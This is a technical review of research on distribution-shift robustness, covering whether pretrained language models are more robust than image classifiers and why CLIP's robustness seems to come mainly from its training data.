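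The correlation of 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 seems to contradict Taori and colleagues, who found only 0.24, probably because the two studies measured robustness differently. Laugros and colleagues used the plain loss of accuracy, because industry generally does. They note that this measure requires comparing networks with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures, and report that theirs met this condition. But their networks range from ResNet-18, which gets about 70% on ImageNet, to a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram, which gets over 80%. More accurate networks tend to lose less accuracy on both ImageNetV2 and corrupted pictures, and this alone would produce a high correlation. A high score on a well-chosen set of corruptions is therefore a reasonable sign that a network will do well on unfamiliar photographs, but it may only reflect higher accuracy in general, which a test on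 ordinary photographs would also have shown.

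## Whether language models are more robust than vision models, 2020 to 2026

No method in the image experiments of 2020 helped with every shift, but language models seemed to have much less trouble. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, opened by describing many recent language models as already robust and vision models as largely fragile. Its evidence was a study of text that Hendrycks had led earlier that year. Pretraining helped a great deal on some of that study's tasks, but the paper was comparing pretrained language models with image classifiers that had mostly been trained only on ImageNet. Later experiments on question answering found losses and trends much like those in vision.

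### The 2020 study of text

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues made shifts out of seven existing datasets. They either split a dataset by the source of each text, or trained on one dataset and tested on a similar one. The datasets cover four tasks:

- Reviews: the model decides whether a review is positive or negative, or how many stars it gave. The shifts are between short film reviews by experts (SST-2) and long ones by the public (IMDb), between cuisines on Yelp, and between types of product on Amazon.
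- Sentence similarity: the model rates how close two sentences are in meaning. The sentences come from news or from captions.
- Reading comprehension: the model answers questions about articles from CNN or the Daily Mail.
- Entailment: the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences come from telephone calls, face-to-face conversations or letters.

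The study compared thirteen models. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, ignores word order. Several others start from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent how each word is typically used. They combine these vectors by averaging, with a convolutional network, or with an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory. The newest were pretrained Transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa, in which the whole network, not just the word vectors, is trained on general text before being fine-tuned on a task.

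Each cell in the table gives the score on text like the training text, then the score on the shifted text. Sentence similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The other scores are accuracies in percent.

| Training text → shifted text | LSTM | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions (similarity) | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
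| Headlines → other news sentences (similarity) | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

On captions, the LSTM lost more than 35 points, about half its score, while RoBERTa improved slightly. On entailment, a BERT model trained on telephone calls scored 81.4% on other telephone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

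The pretrained models were not robust to every shift. RoBERTa lost almost 16 points between headlines and other news sentences, and BERT did poorly at rating music reviews after training on reviews of baby clothes. Some of the steady scores are also weak evidence of robustness. The LSTM handled the change of cuisine about as well as RoBERTa did, so that shift was easy for all the models. For entailment, the published results cover only pretrained Transformers, so they don't show whether older models would have lost more.

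The reading comprehension results show another problem. BERT Base scored 53.2 on CNN questions and 46.7 on Daily Mail questions after training on CNN, which looks like a loss of 6.5 points. After training on the Daily Mail, however, it scored 48.2 on the Daily Mail and 51.8 on CNN, a gain of 3.6. Hendrycks and colleagues inferred that the two sets of questions differ in difficulty. A fairer way to measure the cost of the shift is to keep the test questions fixed and change the training articles:

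| Model | Cost on CNN questions | Cost on Daily Mail questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document QA (older, not a Transformer) | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| BERT Base | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa | −1.5 | 0.8 |

By this measure, the change of newspaper barely lowered reading comprehension scores, even for the older model. On video captions, the same calculation gives a drop of 47.6 points for the LSTM and 0.6 for RoBERTa. So pretraining had a very large advantage on sentence similarity and almost none on reading comprehension.

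Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models could detect unfamiliar text. They gave film-review classifiers texts that were not film reviews and flagged any text the model classified with low confidence. When the threshold was set to flag 95% of the non-reviews, the LSTM also flagged 92% of real reviews, close to the 95% expected from guessing. BERT Base flagged 33% of real reviews and RoBERTa 43%. RoBERTa performed better than BERT Base under most shifts but was worse at detecting them.

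### The two contrasts with vision

Larger versions of BERT and the related model ALBERT did not have smaller accuracy gaps than the smaller versions, whereas larger image classifiers usually do. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that in-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted data poorly. Among models trained on IMDb reviews, for example, an LSTM and a convolutional network scored 89.9% and 91.0% on IMDb but 63.7% and 83.0% on SST-2. They wrote only that in-distribution accuracy was "not perfectly predictive", which is also true of most image test sets. Others sometimes state the contrast with vision models more strongly.

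Whether size affects robustness differently in language and vision models depends on the measure. Larger image classifiers have smaller accuracy gaps under distribution shift but little or no extra effective robustness. Later work on question answering found that larger language models also had little or no extra effective robustness, which suggests that the two fields agree on that measure.

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected the idea that pretrained Transformers are more robust simply because they are more accurate. They considered three other causes: the variety of the pretraining text, its amount, and self-supervised training, which needs no human labels. RoBERTa, which trained on more text than BERT, was usually more robust. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because BERT trained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the GloVe word vectors in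 some of the less robust models came from roughly 840 billion.

This comparison between GloVe and BERT rules out the idea that training on more text always makes a model more robust, but it doesn't identify the cause of the difference. GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, and the network that combines the vectors has to learn everything else from the task's own training data. BERT's pretrained network already takes context into account. The difference in robustness could therefore come from how much of the model was pretrained.

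### Whether the two fields' tests are comparable

Comparing RoBERTa with ResNet-50 changes both the field, from language to vision, and the amount of pretraining. The closest counterpart in language to an ordinary ResNet-50 is the LSTM, which learned mostly from one labelled dataset and was often fragile too. RoBERTa's counterpart in vision would be a classifier pretrained on pictures from across the web, such as the network pretrained on Instagram.

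The number of possible answers also matters. Most of the text tasks had two, three or five labels, against ImageNet's 1,000. Suppose a shift makes a fifth of the test examples unrecognizable, so that a model with 90% accuracy can only guess on them. With two labels, half of its guesses are right, and accuracy falls to

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

With 1,000 labels, almost none of the guesses are right, and accuracy falls to 72%. The same damage lowers accuracy by 8 points in one case and 18 in the other. This objection doesn't apply to sentence similarity, which has no labels to guess from.

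Moving from American to Japanese restaurants also seems a smaller change than moving from photographs to embroidery, but there was no common scale for comparing the sizes of such shifts. Human performance is the best substitute, but the 2020 study did not measure it.

### New test sets for question answering

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) measured the robustness of question-answering models to distribution shift in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, using a method close to that of ImageNetV2, which two of them had helped build. They repeated the construction of SQuAD, a test in which the answer to each question is a stretch of text in a short Wikipedia passage. One new test set again used Wikipedia. The others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, with the same instructions, pay and processing, so only the source of the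 passages changed.

Miller and colleagues argued that the existing datasets paired in earlier studies differ in too many ways, including who wrote the questions and how. People's scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, another question-answering dataset, so a 10-point drop in a model's score between them may not indicate a weakness.

The team tested over 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard. The score is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. The human scores come from team members, who first practised on 500 questions.

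| New passages | Average drop, models | Drop, people | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The small drop on Wikipedia is good evidence that years of competition had not overfitted models to the old test. People's scores fell about as much on new Wikipedia passages as on Reddit and Amazon, so the change of source itself had almost no effect on them, but it lowered the models' scores a great deal. Miller and colleagues tried to explain the models' losses by the type of answer, the sentence structure and the kind of reasoning required, but each of these explained at most a small part.

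Scores on the old test predicted scores on the new ones well, with a straight line accounting for between 89% and 99% of the variation. This conflicts with the view that in-distribution accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness in language. As with image classifiers, the fit was better on the probit scale.

The line can also be used to check whether BERT was unusually robust. An older model called BiDAF scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon passages, and an improved version scored 85.9 and 69.2. A line through these two models on the probit scale predicts an Amazon score of 81.5 for BERT-Large, which scored 92.7 on SQuAD. Its actual Amazon score was 80.8. BERT-Large lost 12 points and BiDAF lost 21, but BERT-Large's higher SQuAD score accounts for the whole difference. On the film reviews in the 2020 study, however, BERT and the LSTM scored almost the same before the shift and 24 points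 apart after it. Pretraining therefore brought effective robustness on some tasks, but apparently not on SQuAD-style question answering.

Miller and colleagues also tested models trained on six question-answering datasets. The best was well above the line on Reddit and Amazon passages, but many others gained little or nothing. Extra training data had been just as unreliable at making image classifiers robust.

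### Fine-tuning, size and the number of examples

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models, using SQuAD as the in-distribution test and 15 other datasets as shifts. Models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD followed the same trend between in-distribution and shifted performance, whatever their architecture. Size was not strongly related to effective robustness, and two training methods meant to increase robustness did not move models off the trend. Awadalla and colleagues called their results analogous to those in vision and suspected a shared mechanism.

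The exceptions were models with little or no training on SQuAD. A zero-shot model gets only the passage and the question. An in-context model also gets a few solved examples in its input, but its parameters stay the same. Both kinds were well above the trend. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but about the same on the other datasets. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell.

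Part of the in-context model's higher effective robustness is to be expected, because fine-tuning on SQuAD teaches a model habits that help only on SQuAD, such as how long its answers should be. A model without those habits has no such advantage to lose on other datasets. The in-context model was no better on the shifted datasets, so its higher effective robustness is no reason to prefer it.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested whether models that need fewer labelled examples to reach a given accuracy are also more robust. They varied one thing at a time across 14 datasets and found that the answer depends on the task:

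| Change | Entailment | Reviews | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | No gain | Gain | No gain |
| More pretraining text | Gain | Gain | No gain |

The entries are averages of effective robustness, and results for individual pairs of datasets often contradicted them. For instance, larger models did better on the short reviews in SST-2 but no better on the long ones in IMDb. Liu and colleagues thought this was because models of any size had trouble with whole paragraphs after training on single sentences. They also found that, on reviews and entailment, zero-shot use was no more robust than light fine-tuning with a written prompt, so the exception Awadalla and colleagues found may not extend far beyond question answering.

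The middle column and bottom row also qualify the 2020 study's findings. Model size sometimes helps in language, and the amount of pretraining text can matter a lot when everything else is held constant, though it can't explain the difference between GloVe and BERT.

### Whether the early tests were too easy

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that language models had looked robust because researchers had chosen mild shifts. They converted the texts in seven sentiment datasets into lists of numbers to compare the datasets' average content. IMDb and SST, a standard pair that the 2020 study had also used, scored 84.6 out of 100 for similarity, among the highest of all pairs. A model trained on Amazon reviews scored higher on IMDb (92.7%) than on new Amazon reviews (90.9%), but only 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a set of sentences,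 some of them written to mislead models.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion from 101 combinations of training and test data in recent papers. For 14 of them, at least one fine-tuned model was over 90% accurate in-distribution and lost at most 3 points under the shift. No reading comprehension model came close. Most of the tests that language models had passed used a few fixed labels, as expected from the argument about guessing.

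Yuan and colleagues built a harder collection, BOSS, with one training dataset and three shifted ones for each of five tasks. But they chose the shifted datasets partly because a model lost a lot of accuracy on them, and several contain adversarial text. BOSS has some of the same faults as ImageNet-A, so the large accuracy drops on it do not show how well language models perform under typical natural shifts.

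The results also resemble those for vision models in shape. For most sentiment datasets, in-distribution and shifted accuracy followed a line. For question answering, shifted accuracy rose slowly and then steeply, much as it did on ImageNet-A. One of these question-answering test sets consists of questions that people wrote to defeat an existing model, which could explain the curve, but Yuan and colleagues thought the cause was that models learn shortcuts first and the real task later. For entailment, shifted accuracy often fell before it rose. On the adversarial test set ANLI, it stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so the curve reflects little real ability.

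Their similarity scores don't provide a scale for the size of a shift either. By these scores, DynaSent is closer to the Amazon reviews than IMDb is, yet it was far harder. One reason may be that IMDb has no neutral reviews, which removes one source of error.

### Large language models and the exposure problem

Yuan and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, without any training examples. It scored 85.6% on Amazon reviews, 68.3% on the tweets and 74.5% on DynaSent. It was less accurate than the fine-tuned model on the original reviews but much more accurate on the tweets and DynaSent. On news questions it scored 47.7, compared with 63.8 for the fine-tuned model.

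They warned that nobody outside the company could tell which of these datasets the model had already seen. They wrote that only text produced after a model's training data was collected is certain to be a shift. But *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) simply assumes that its test sets are out-of-distribution for the models. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (2023) notes that the field has no standard definition of an out-of-distribution example.

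Old public datasets make it very hard to judge whether commercial language models are more robust than vision models, because the language models' training data may include those datasets. Researchers can still test the question by using models with public training data or by doing part of the training themselves.

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, took the first approach with eight models of up to 13 billion parameters. They collected later, edited versions of Wikipedia passages from six question-answering datasets and kept those that still contained the answer. They then measured how similar each passage was to the text of the same article in the model's training data. The models' accuracy fell by about 6.6 points on average for each drop of a tenth on the similarity scale. Human accuracy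 did not fall consistently, so the edits had not made the questions unanswerable.

The most extreme result was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where one model's accuracy fell from 71.1% for the most similar passages to 12.5% for some of the least similar, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Wu and colleagues had removed every question that the model could answer without the passage, so the remaining yes-or-no questions were those it got wrong unaided. The 12.5% score therefore probably means that the passage rarely corrected the model's wrong answer. This is a failure of reading, but the score exaggerates the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Accuracy fell much less steeply on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

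Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, controlled the fine-tuning data instead. They grouped real requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 by month, type of user and place. For each of 192 shifts, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on requests from outside the target group and one on requests from within it, and had GPT-4o choose the better answer to each of 100 new requests from that group. Both copies had the same pretraining, so exposure to similar requests during pretraining can't explain why one beats the other.

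The shifted copy lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the users were of a different type. The abstract calls this a performance drop, but the percentages measure how often the copy lost, not how much its accuracy fell. A copy whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison. Heavy users may send many similar requests, in which case the other copy had been fine-tuned on near duplicates of the test. The result shows that the choice of fine-tuning data makes a consistent difference, but not how large that difference is for a user.

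*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) studied how a language model's prediction error on one body of text relates to its error on another, or on a task. The pretraining data determined this relationship, while model size and even large differences in architecture usually had little effect.

### What survives of the contrast

The original contrast still holds as a claim about pretraining. On sentence similarity and film reviews, fully pretrained models lost far less performance under distribution shift than models that started from word vectors, and their higher in-distribution scores do not explain the difference. This compares two kinds of language model, so it gives no reason to think that robustness is easier to achieve with text than with images.

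A fair comparison between the fields would need equally broad pretraining, similar numbers of possible answers, and shifts that lower people's scores by about the same amount, and nobody has run one. The closest is between ImageNetV2 and the new SQuAD, two test sets built by the same method. BERT-Large lost 12 points on Amazon passages, where people lost 3. ResNet-50 lost 13 on ImageNetV2, where trained people lost about 1 under more lenient marking. The scores are on different scales, and part of the ImageNetV2 drop came from how its builders selected the photographs, but the pretrained language model does not look more robust.

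## CLIP and the training-data explanation, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained about as broadly as the pretrained language models. It learned from 400 million pictures and their captions. On ImageNetV2, it lost about half as much accuracy as ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Its advantage was much larger on artworks and on the photographs in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

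CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Researchers who ran experiments over the next two years mostly attributed its robustness to the training images rather than to the captions or the training method. They also found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet removes much of its advantage.

### Training on captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, started with a list of 500,000 search terms, including every word that appears at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. For each term, they collected up to 20,000 pictures from public websites where the text accompanying the picture contained the term. This text took the place of labels, so they did not need annotators.

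CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same for both networks. The similarity between a picture and a text is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pictures and their captions. The networks have to match every picture with its own caption. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, the loss for picture *i* is

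loss = −ln [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ / *τ*)]

The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption, so the loss is small when this probability is close to 1. The temperature *τ*, which CLIP also learns, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Each caption has a corresponding loss over all the pictures, and training reduces the average of the picture and caption losses. This is called a *contrastive loss* because reducing it makes matching pairs more similar and other pairs less similar.

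Radford and colleagues chose this loss for its efficiency, not for robustness. They first trained a network to write the captions, but it learned to recognize ImageNet categories only a third as fast as a network that just predicted which words a caption contained. Switching from predicting words to matching captions to images then made learning four times as efficient.

### Classifying with category names

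To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon", and chooses the most similar one. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with the lemon text, 0.20 with the banana text and 0.10 with the bus text. Suppose also that *τ* is 0.07, its value at the start of training. Dividing the similarities by *τ* and taking exponentials gives 72.7, 17.4 and 4.2. Dividing each of these by their sum gives probabilities of about 77%, 18% and 4%.

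This is *zero-shot classification*, because CLIP needs the names of the categories but no labelled examples of the task. A name alone can be ambiguous, as with ImageNet's two "crane" categories, one for the machine and one for the bird. Captions are also rarely a single word, and putting "a photo of a" before the name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates, including "a photo of a big" and "a photo of a small", added another 3.5 points.

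The best CLIP model, a large vision transformer, used none of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images but scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50.

### The first robustness results

This match in ImageNet accuracy makes CLIP and ResNet-50 easy to compare under distribution shift. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) tabulates the scores from Radford and colleagues on five shifted test sets alongside those that ordinary ImageNet networks had reached in earlier experiments.

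| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 88.9% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs selected for errors) | 77.2% | 2.2% |
| ObjectNet | 70.0% | 29% (ResNet-152) |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 60.2% | – |

The difference on ImageNet-A is exaggerated because the dataset includes only photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. Neither CLIP nor ResNet-50 was used to select the other test sets, so the differences on those are better evidence. CLIP's ObjectNet score is, if anything, slightly too low, because using ObjectNet's own category names would have raised it by 2.3 points.

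Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 can be calculated from a baseline published by Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*:

logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

The baseline predicts 64.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a model with 76.2% on ImageNet. CLIP's effective robustness is therefore 5.9 points, nearly three times the best result from extra training data in the 2020 comparison of 204 models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that zero-shot CLIP models were well above the baseline when it averaged accuracy over the same five shifts.

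Radford and colleagues report that CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in tissue images, counting objects and recognizing German traffic signs. The evidence for its robustness covers everyday objects and the test sets that researchers had derived from ImageNet.

### Five possible causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible explanations for CLIP's robustness:

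- the size of the training set
- the kinds of pictures in it, or the training distribution
- captions in place of labels during training
- text prompts in place of a fixed list of outputs during testing
- the contrastive loss

Radford and colleagues had already found that the architecture and size of the image network did not affect CLIP's effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out training-set size as an explanation because, in earlier experiments, training on random subsets of a dataset had lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Those experiments give little evidence about whether 400 million web images are better than 4 million.

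### Captions and labels for the same pictures

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both captions and reliable labels. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet included their web addresses, so the team could recover the original titles, descriptions and tags. The result, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 pictures from the ImageNet training set. The text contains the category name for 94% of them.

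They trained one group of networks on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the labels in the usual way. Both groups used the same ResNet-50 design for the pictures. The label-trained network was much more accurate when both used all the pictures (48.7% on ImageNet against 31.5%), so a fair comparison has to use label-trained networks that saw fewer pictures:

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
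|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the pictures | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Captions, all the pictures | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of the pictures | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

If captions made networks more robust, the middle row would be clearly above the level expected from the other two rows. It is slightly below that level on three of the shifted sets and about 2 points above it on ObjectNet. Captions may therefore have helped a little on ObjectNet, but none of these differences is close to CLIP's advantage.

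Half a million captions may be too few to learn language from, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3% when they kept this network fixed, but effective robustness did not improve. Replacing the Flickr text with "a photo of a" and the category name raised accuracy much more, to 50.5%, again without improving effective robustness. Much of what people write under their photographs seems to make ImageNet's categories harder to learn.

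### Training on YFCC without a language model

Fang and colleagues then took 14.8 million pictures with English titles or descriptions from YFCC, a public collection of Flickr uploads, and removed most of the language. Training on these pictures and their text with CLIP's method does produce effective robustness.

1. They started with a network trained on the pictures alone by a method called SimCLR, which also uses a contrastive loss. It teaches the network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture.
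2. They searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet categories. A picture whose text mentioned a church, for example, got the label "church". They discarded pictures that matched no category or more than one, which left 1.7 million.
3. They fine-tuned the network on these labels for one pass through the data.

The labels were uneven. The most common category had 280,351 pictures, while 47 categories had none. Even so, the network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the YFCC pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Their ImageNet accuracies are close enough that their shifted accuracies can be compared directly, and the two models show about the same robustness.

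Both were more robust than networks trained on ImageNet pictures. The network trained on labels for 60% of ImageNet-Captions was more accurate on ImageNet (41.2%), but its accuracy averaged only 17.0% on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The architectures in this comparison also differed, but architecture had made no difference to the effective robustness of the original CLIP models.

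This experiment still used language, because the labels came from matching words in the captions. But the network never processed any text, so it could not have learned robustness from the captions' meaning.

### Prompts and contrastive losses

To test the effect of prompts, Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred tests on a trained CLIP model with different templates, different category names, no template, or random words around the name. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making CLIP less accurate. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

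A calculation with an ordinary ResNet-50 shows how guessing can produce effective robustness. If the network guesses at random on half the pictures, its accuracy falls from 76.1% to about 38% on ImageNet and from 63.3% to about 32% on ImageNetV2. The baseline predicts 28% on ImageNetV2 for a network that scores 38% on ImageNet, so the guessing network has an effective robustness of about 3.5 points, even though it is less accurate on both sets. CLIP's result has a different explanation, since CLIP is as accurate on ImageNet as ResNet-50.

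Fang and colleagues also tested networks pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR and two similar methods, and found little or no effective robustness. Networks trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture did somewhat better, though still much worse than CLIP, and the researchers could not explain why.

Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions matter indirectly, because they make it practical to train on unlabelled images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models in 2025.

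The experiments give stronger evidence that captions, prompts and losses contribute little to CLIP's robustness than that the training distribution explains it. Fang and colleagues showed that training on YFCC images produces more robust networks than training on ImageNet images, but they did not identify which properties of the YFCC images help. Their controlled networks had accuracies of 30% to 50%, compared with 76% for CLIP, so they had to assume that their findings would hold at the higher accuracy.

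### How the choice of labels changes the result

In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) doubted that assumption. They compared CLIP's method with ordinary training on labels, using the same pictures for both and taking the labels from words in the captions. When trained on LAION or Conceptual Captions, two collections of captioned web pictures, the label-trained networks were sometimes more robust than those trained by CLIP's method, but when trained on YFCC they were always less robust.

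So the training method can matter even when the pictures are the same, though training on captions is not consistently better. The YFCC result seems to conflict with that of Fang and colleagues, whose label-trained network was about as robust as CLIP. The results probably differ because Fang and colleagues first trained their network on all 14.8 million pictures without using labels, while Feuer and colleagues trained only on the labelled pictures.

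The choice of training pictures also made a large difference. A network trained with CLIP's method on 2 million random YFCC pictures scored 11.9% on ImageNet and averaged 5.4% on four shifted sets. One trained on 2.2 million pictures whose text clearly matched one ImageNet category scored 16.7% and 10.8%. Accuracy on the shifted sets doubled with only slightly more data, although part of this gain comes from higher accuracy overall.

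Feuer and colleagues then restricted the task to 100 ImageNet categories so they could train accurate networks on much smaller datasets. The table shows their results when they added pictures to the ImageNet ones. The shifted accuracy is again an average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

| Training pictures | Labels: ImageNet | Labels: shifted | Captions: ImageNet | Captions: shifted |
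|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124,000 from ImageNet | 80.1% | 33.3% | 57.4% | 21.7% |
| Plus 589,000 from Open Images and LAION | 83.3% | 54.6% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| Plus 2.2 million from YFCC instead | 55.3% | 18.1% | 66.8% | 27.2% |

In the second row, training on labels raised shifted accuracy by 21 points and ImageNet accuracy by only 3, so the gain is mostly in robustness. Open Images has labels checked by people, and the LAION pictures had already passed an automatic filter. The YFCC pictures had noisy labels and mostly belonged to categories outside the test. Adding them made the label-trained network much worse but improved the caption-trained network. CLIP's method seems less affected by messy text, which is an advantage for training on uncleaned web data.

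### Matching CLIP with 2.4 million pictures

In a larger study, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on up to 2.4 million pictures labeled with the same 100 categories. The training data, called JANuS, combined pictures from ImageNet, Open Images, LAION and YFCC.

| Training data | Pictures | ImageNet, 100 categories | Average of four shifted sets |
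|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 0.12 million | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| Plus Open Images | 0.24 million | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| JANuS with more YFCC pictures | 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 categories | 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |

Feuer and colleagues reported in 2022 that CLIP, trained on 400 million images, scored 90.0% on the 100 categories and 70.7% on the shifted sets. They concluded that a standard network trained on 2.4 million images can be about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50.

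The comparison between ImageNet and JANuS, which each have 1.2 million pictures, is the most useful one for explaining CLIP. The network trained on ImageNet was more accurate than the one trained on JANuS on ordinary photographs but 15 points less accurate on the shifted ones. Dataset size and general accuracy can't explain that difference. But JANuS has about 12,000 pictures for each tested category, whereas ImageNet has about 1,300, so the network trained on JANuS also had far more examples of those categories to learn from.

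The comparison with CLIP is also uneven, because the smaller network specializes in 100 categories, while CLIP can classify pictures into any categories someone can name. At 24,000 pictures per category, 1,000 categories would require 24 million pictures, still far fewer than CLIP used. Part of the small dataset also depended on CLIP, itself trained on 400 million pictures, because LAION's creators had used it to filter their pictures. The average may hide weaknesses too, since the 2022 study found that label-trained networks did much worse than caption-trained ones on ImageNet-A.

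Feuer and colleagues also compared more than 650 existing models and argued that architecture matters more than earlier studies had suggested. VOLO-D5, a recent vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, scored 55% on sketches, while VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, scored 25%. VOLO-D5's higher accuracy on ImageNet itself explains some of the difference. But Feuer and colleagues report that the old linear trend does not hold for all recent architectures, even those trained on the same data. The claim that data explains nearly everything is therefore better supported for CLIP than for image classifiers in general.

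### Losing robustness during fine-tuning

Zero-shot CLIP is robust but not especially accurate on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues found that fine-tuning it on ImageNet's labelled pictures raised its ImageNet accuracy but lowered its accuracy on most of the shifted sets. The same happens with smaller versions of CLIP. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that fine-tuning one of them raised its ImageNet accuracy by 12.5 points and lowered its average accuracy on the five shifted sets by 4.5 points.

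Andreassen and colleagues studied this process in BiT networks, which are large ResNets. Some had been pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled pictures. The team measured effective robustness after every pass through the ImageNet training data. It rose to a peak and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks that started from random parameters never had much effective robustness.

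This helps explain why extra training data brought such small gains in 2020. Many of the networks in that comparison had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they could already have lost any robustness from pretraining.

An experiment by Andreassen and colleagues offers another test of the role of captions. They used a BiT network trained on JFT's labels, without captions or a contrastive loss. Instead of fine-tuning it, they matched JFT's categories with similar ones in ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower than CLIP's, but it had about as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The result supports the training-data explanation and suggests that avoiding fine-tuning also matters.

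The pretrained networks made different errors from ordinary ones when they were at their most robust. All the ordinary networks in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test pictures. The best BiT network got a tenth of these right, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 that BiT got right but found no pattern. Mania and Sra had attributed the usual linear trend to models making similar errors, so it makes sense that networks with different errors can depart from it.

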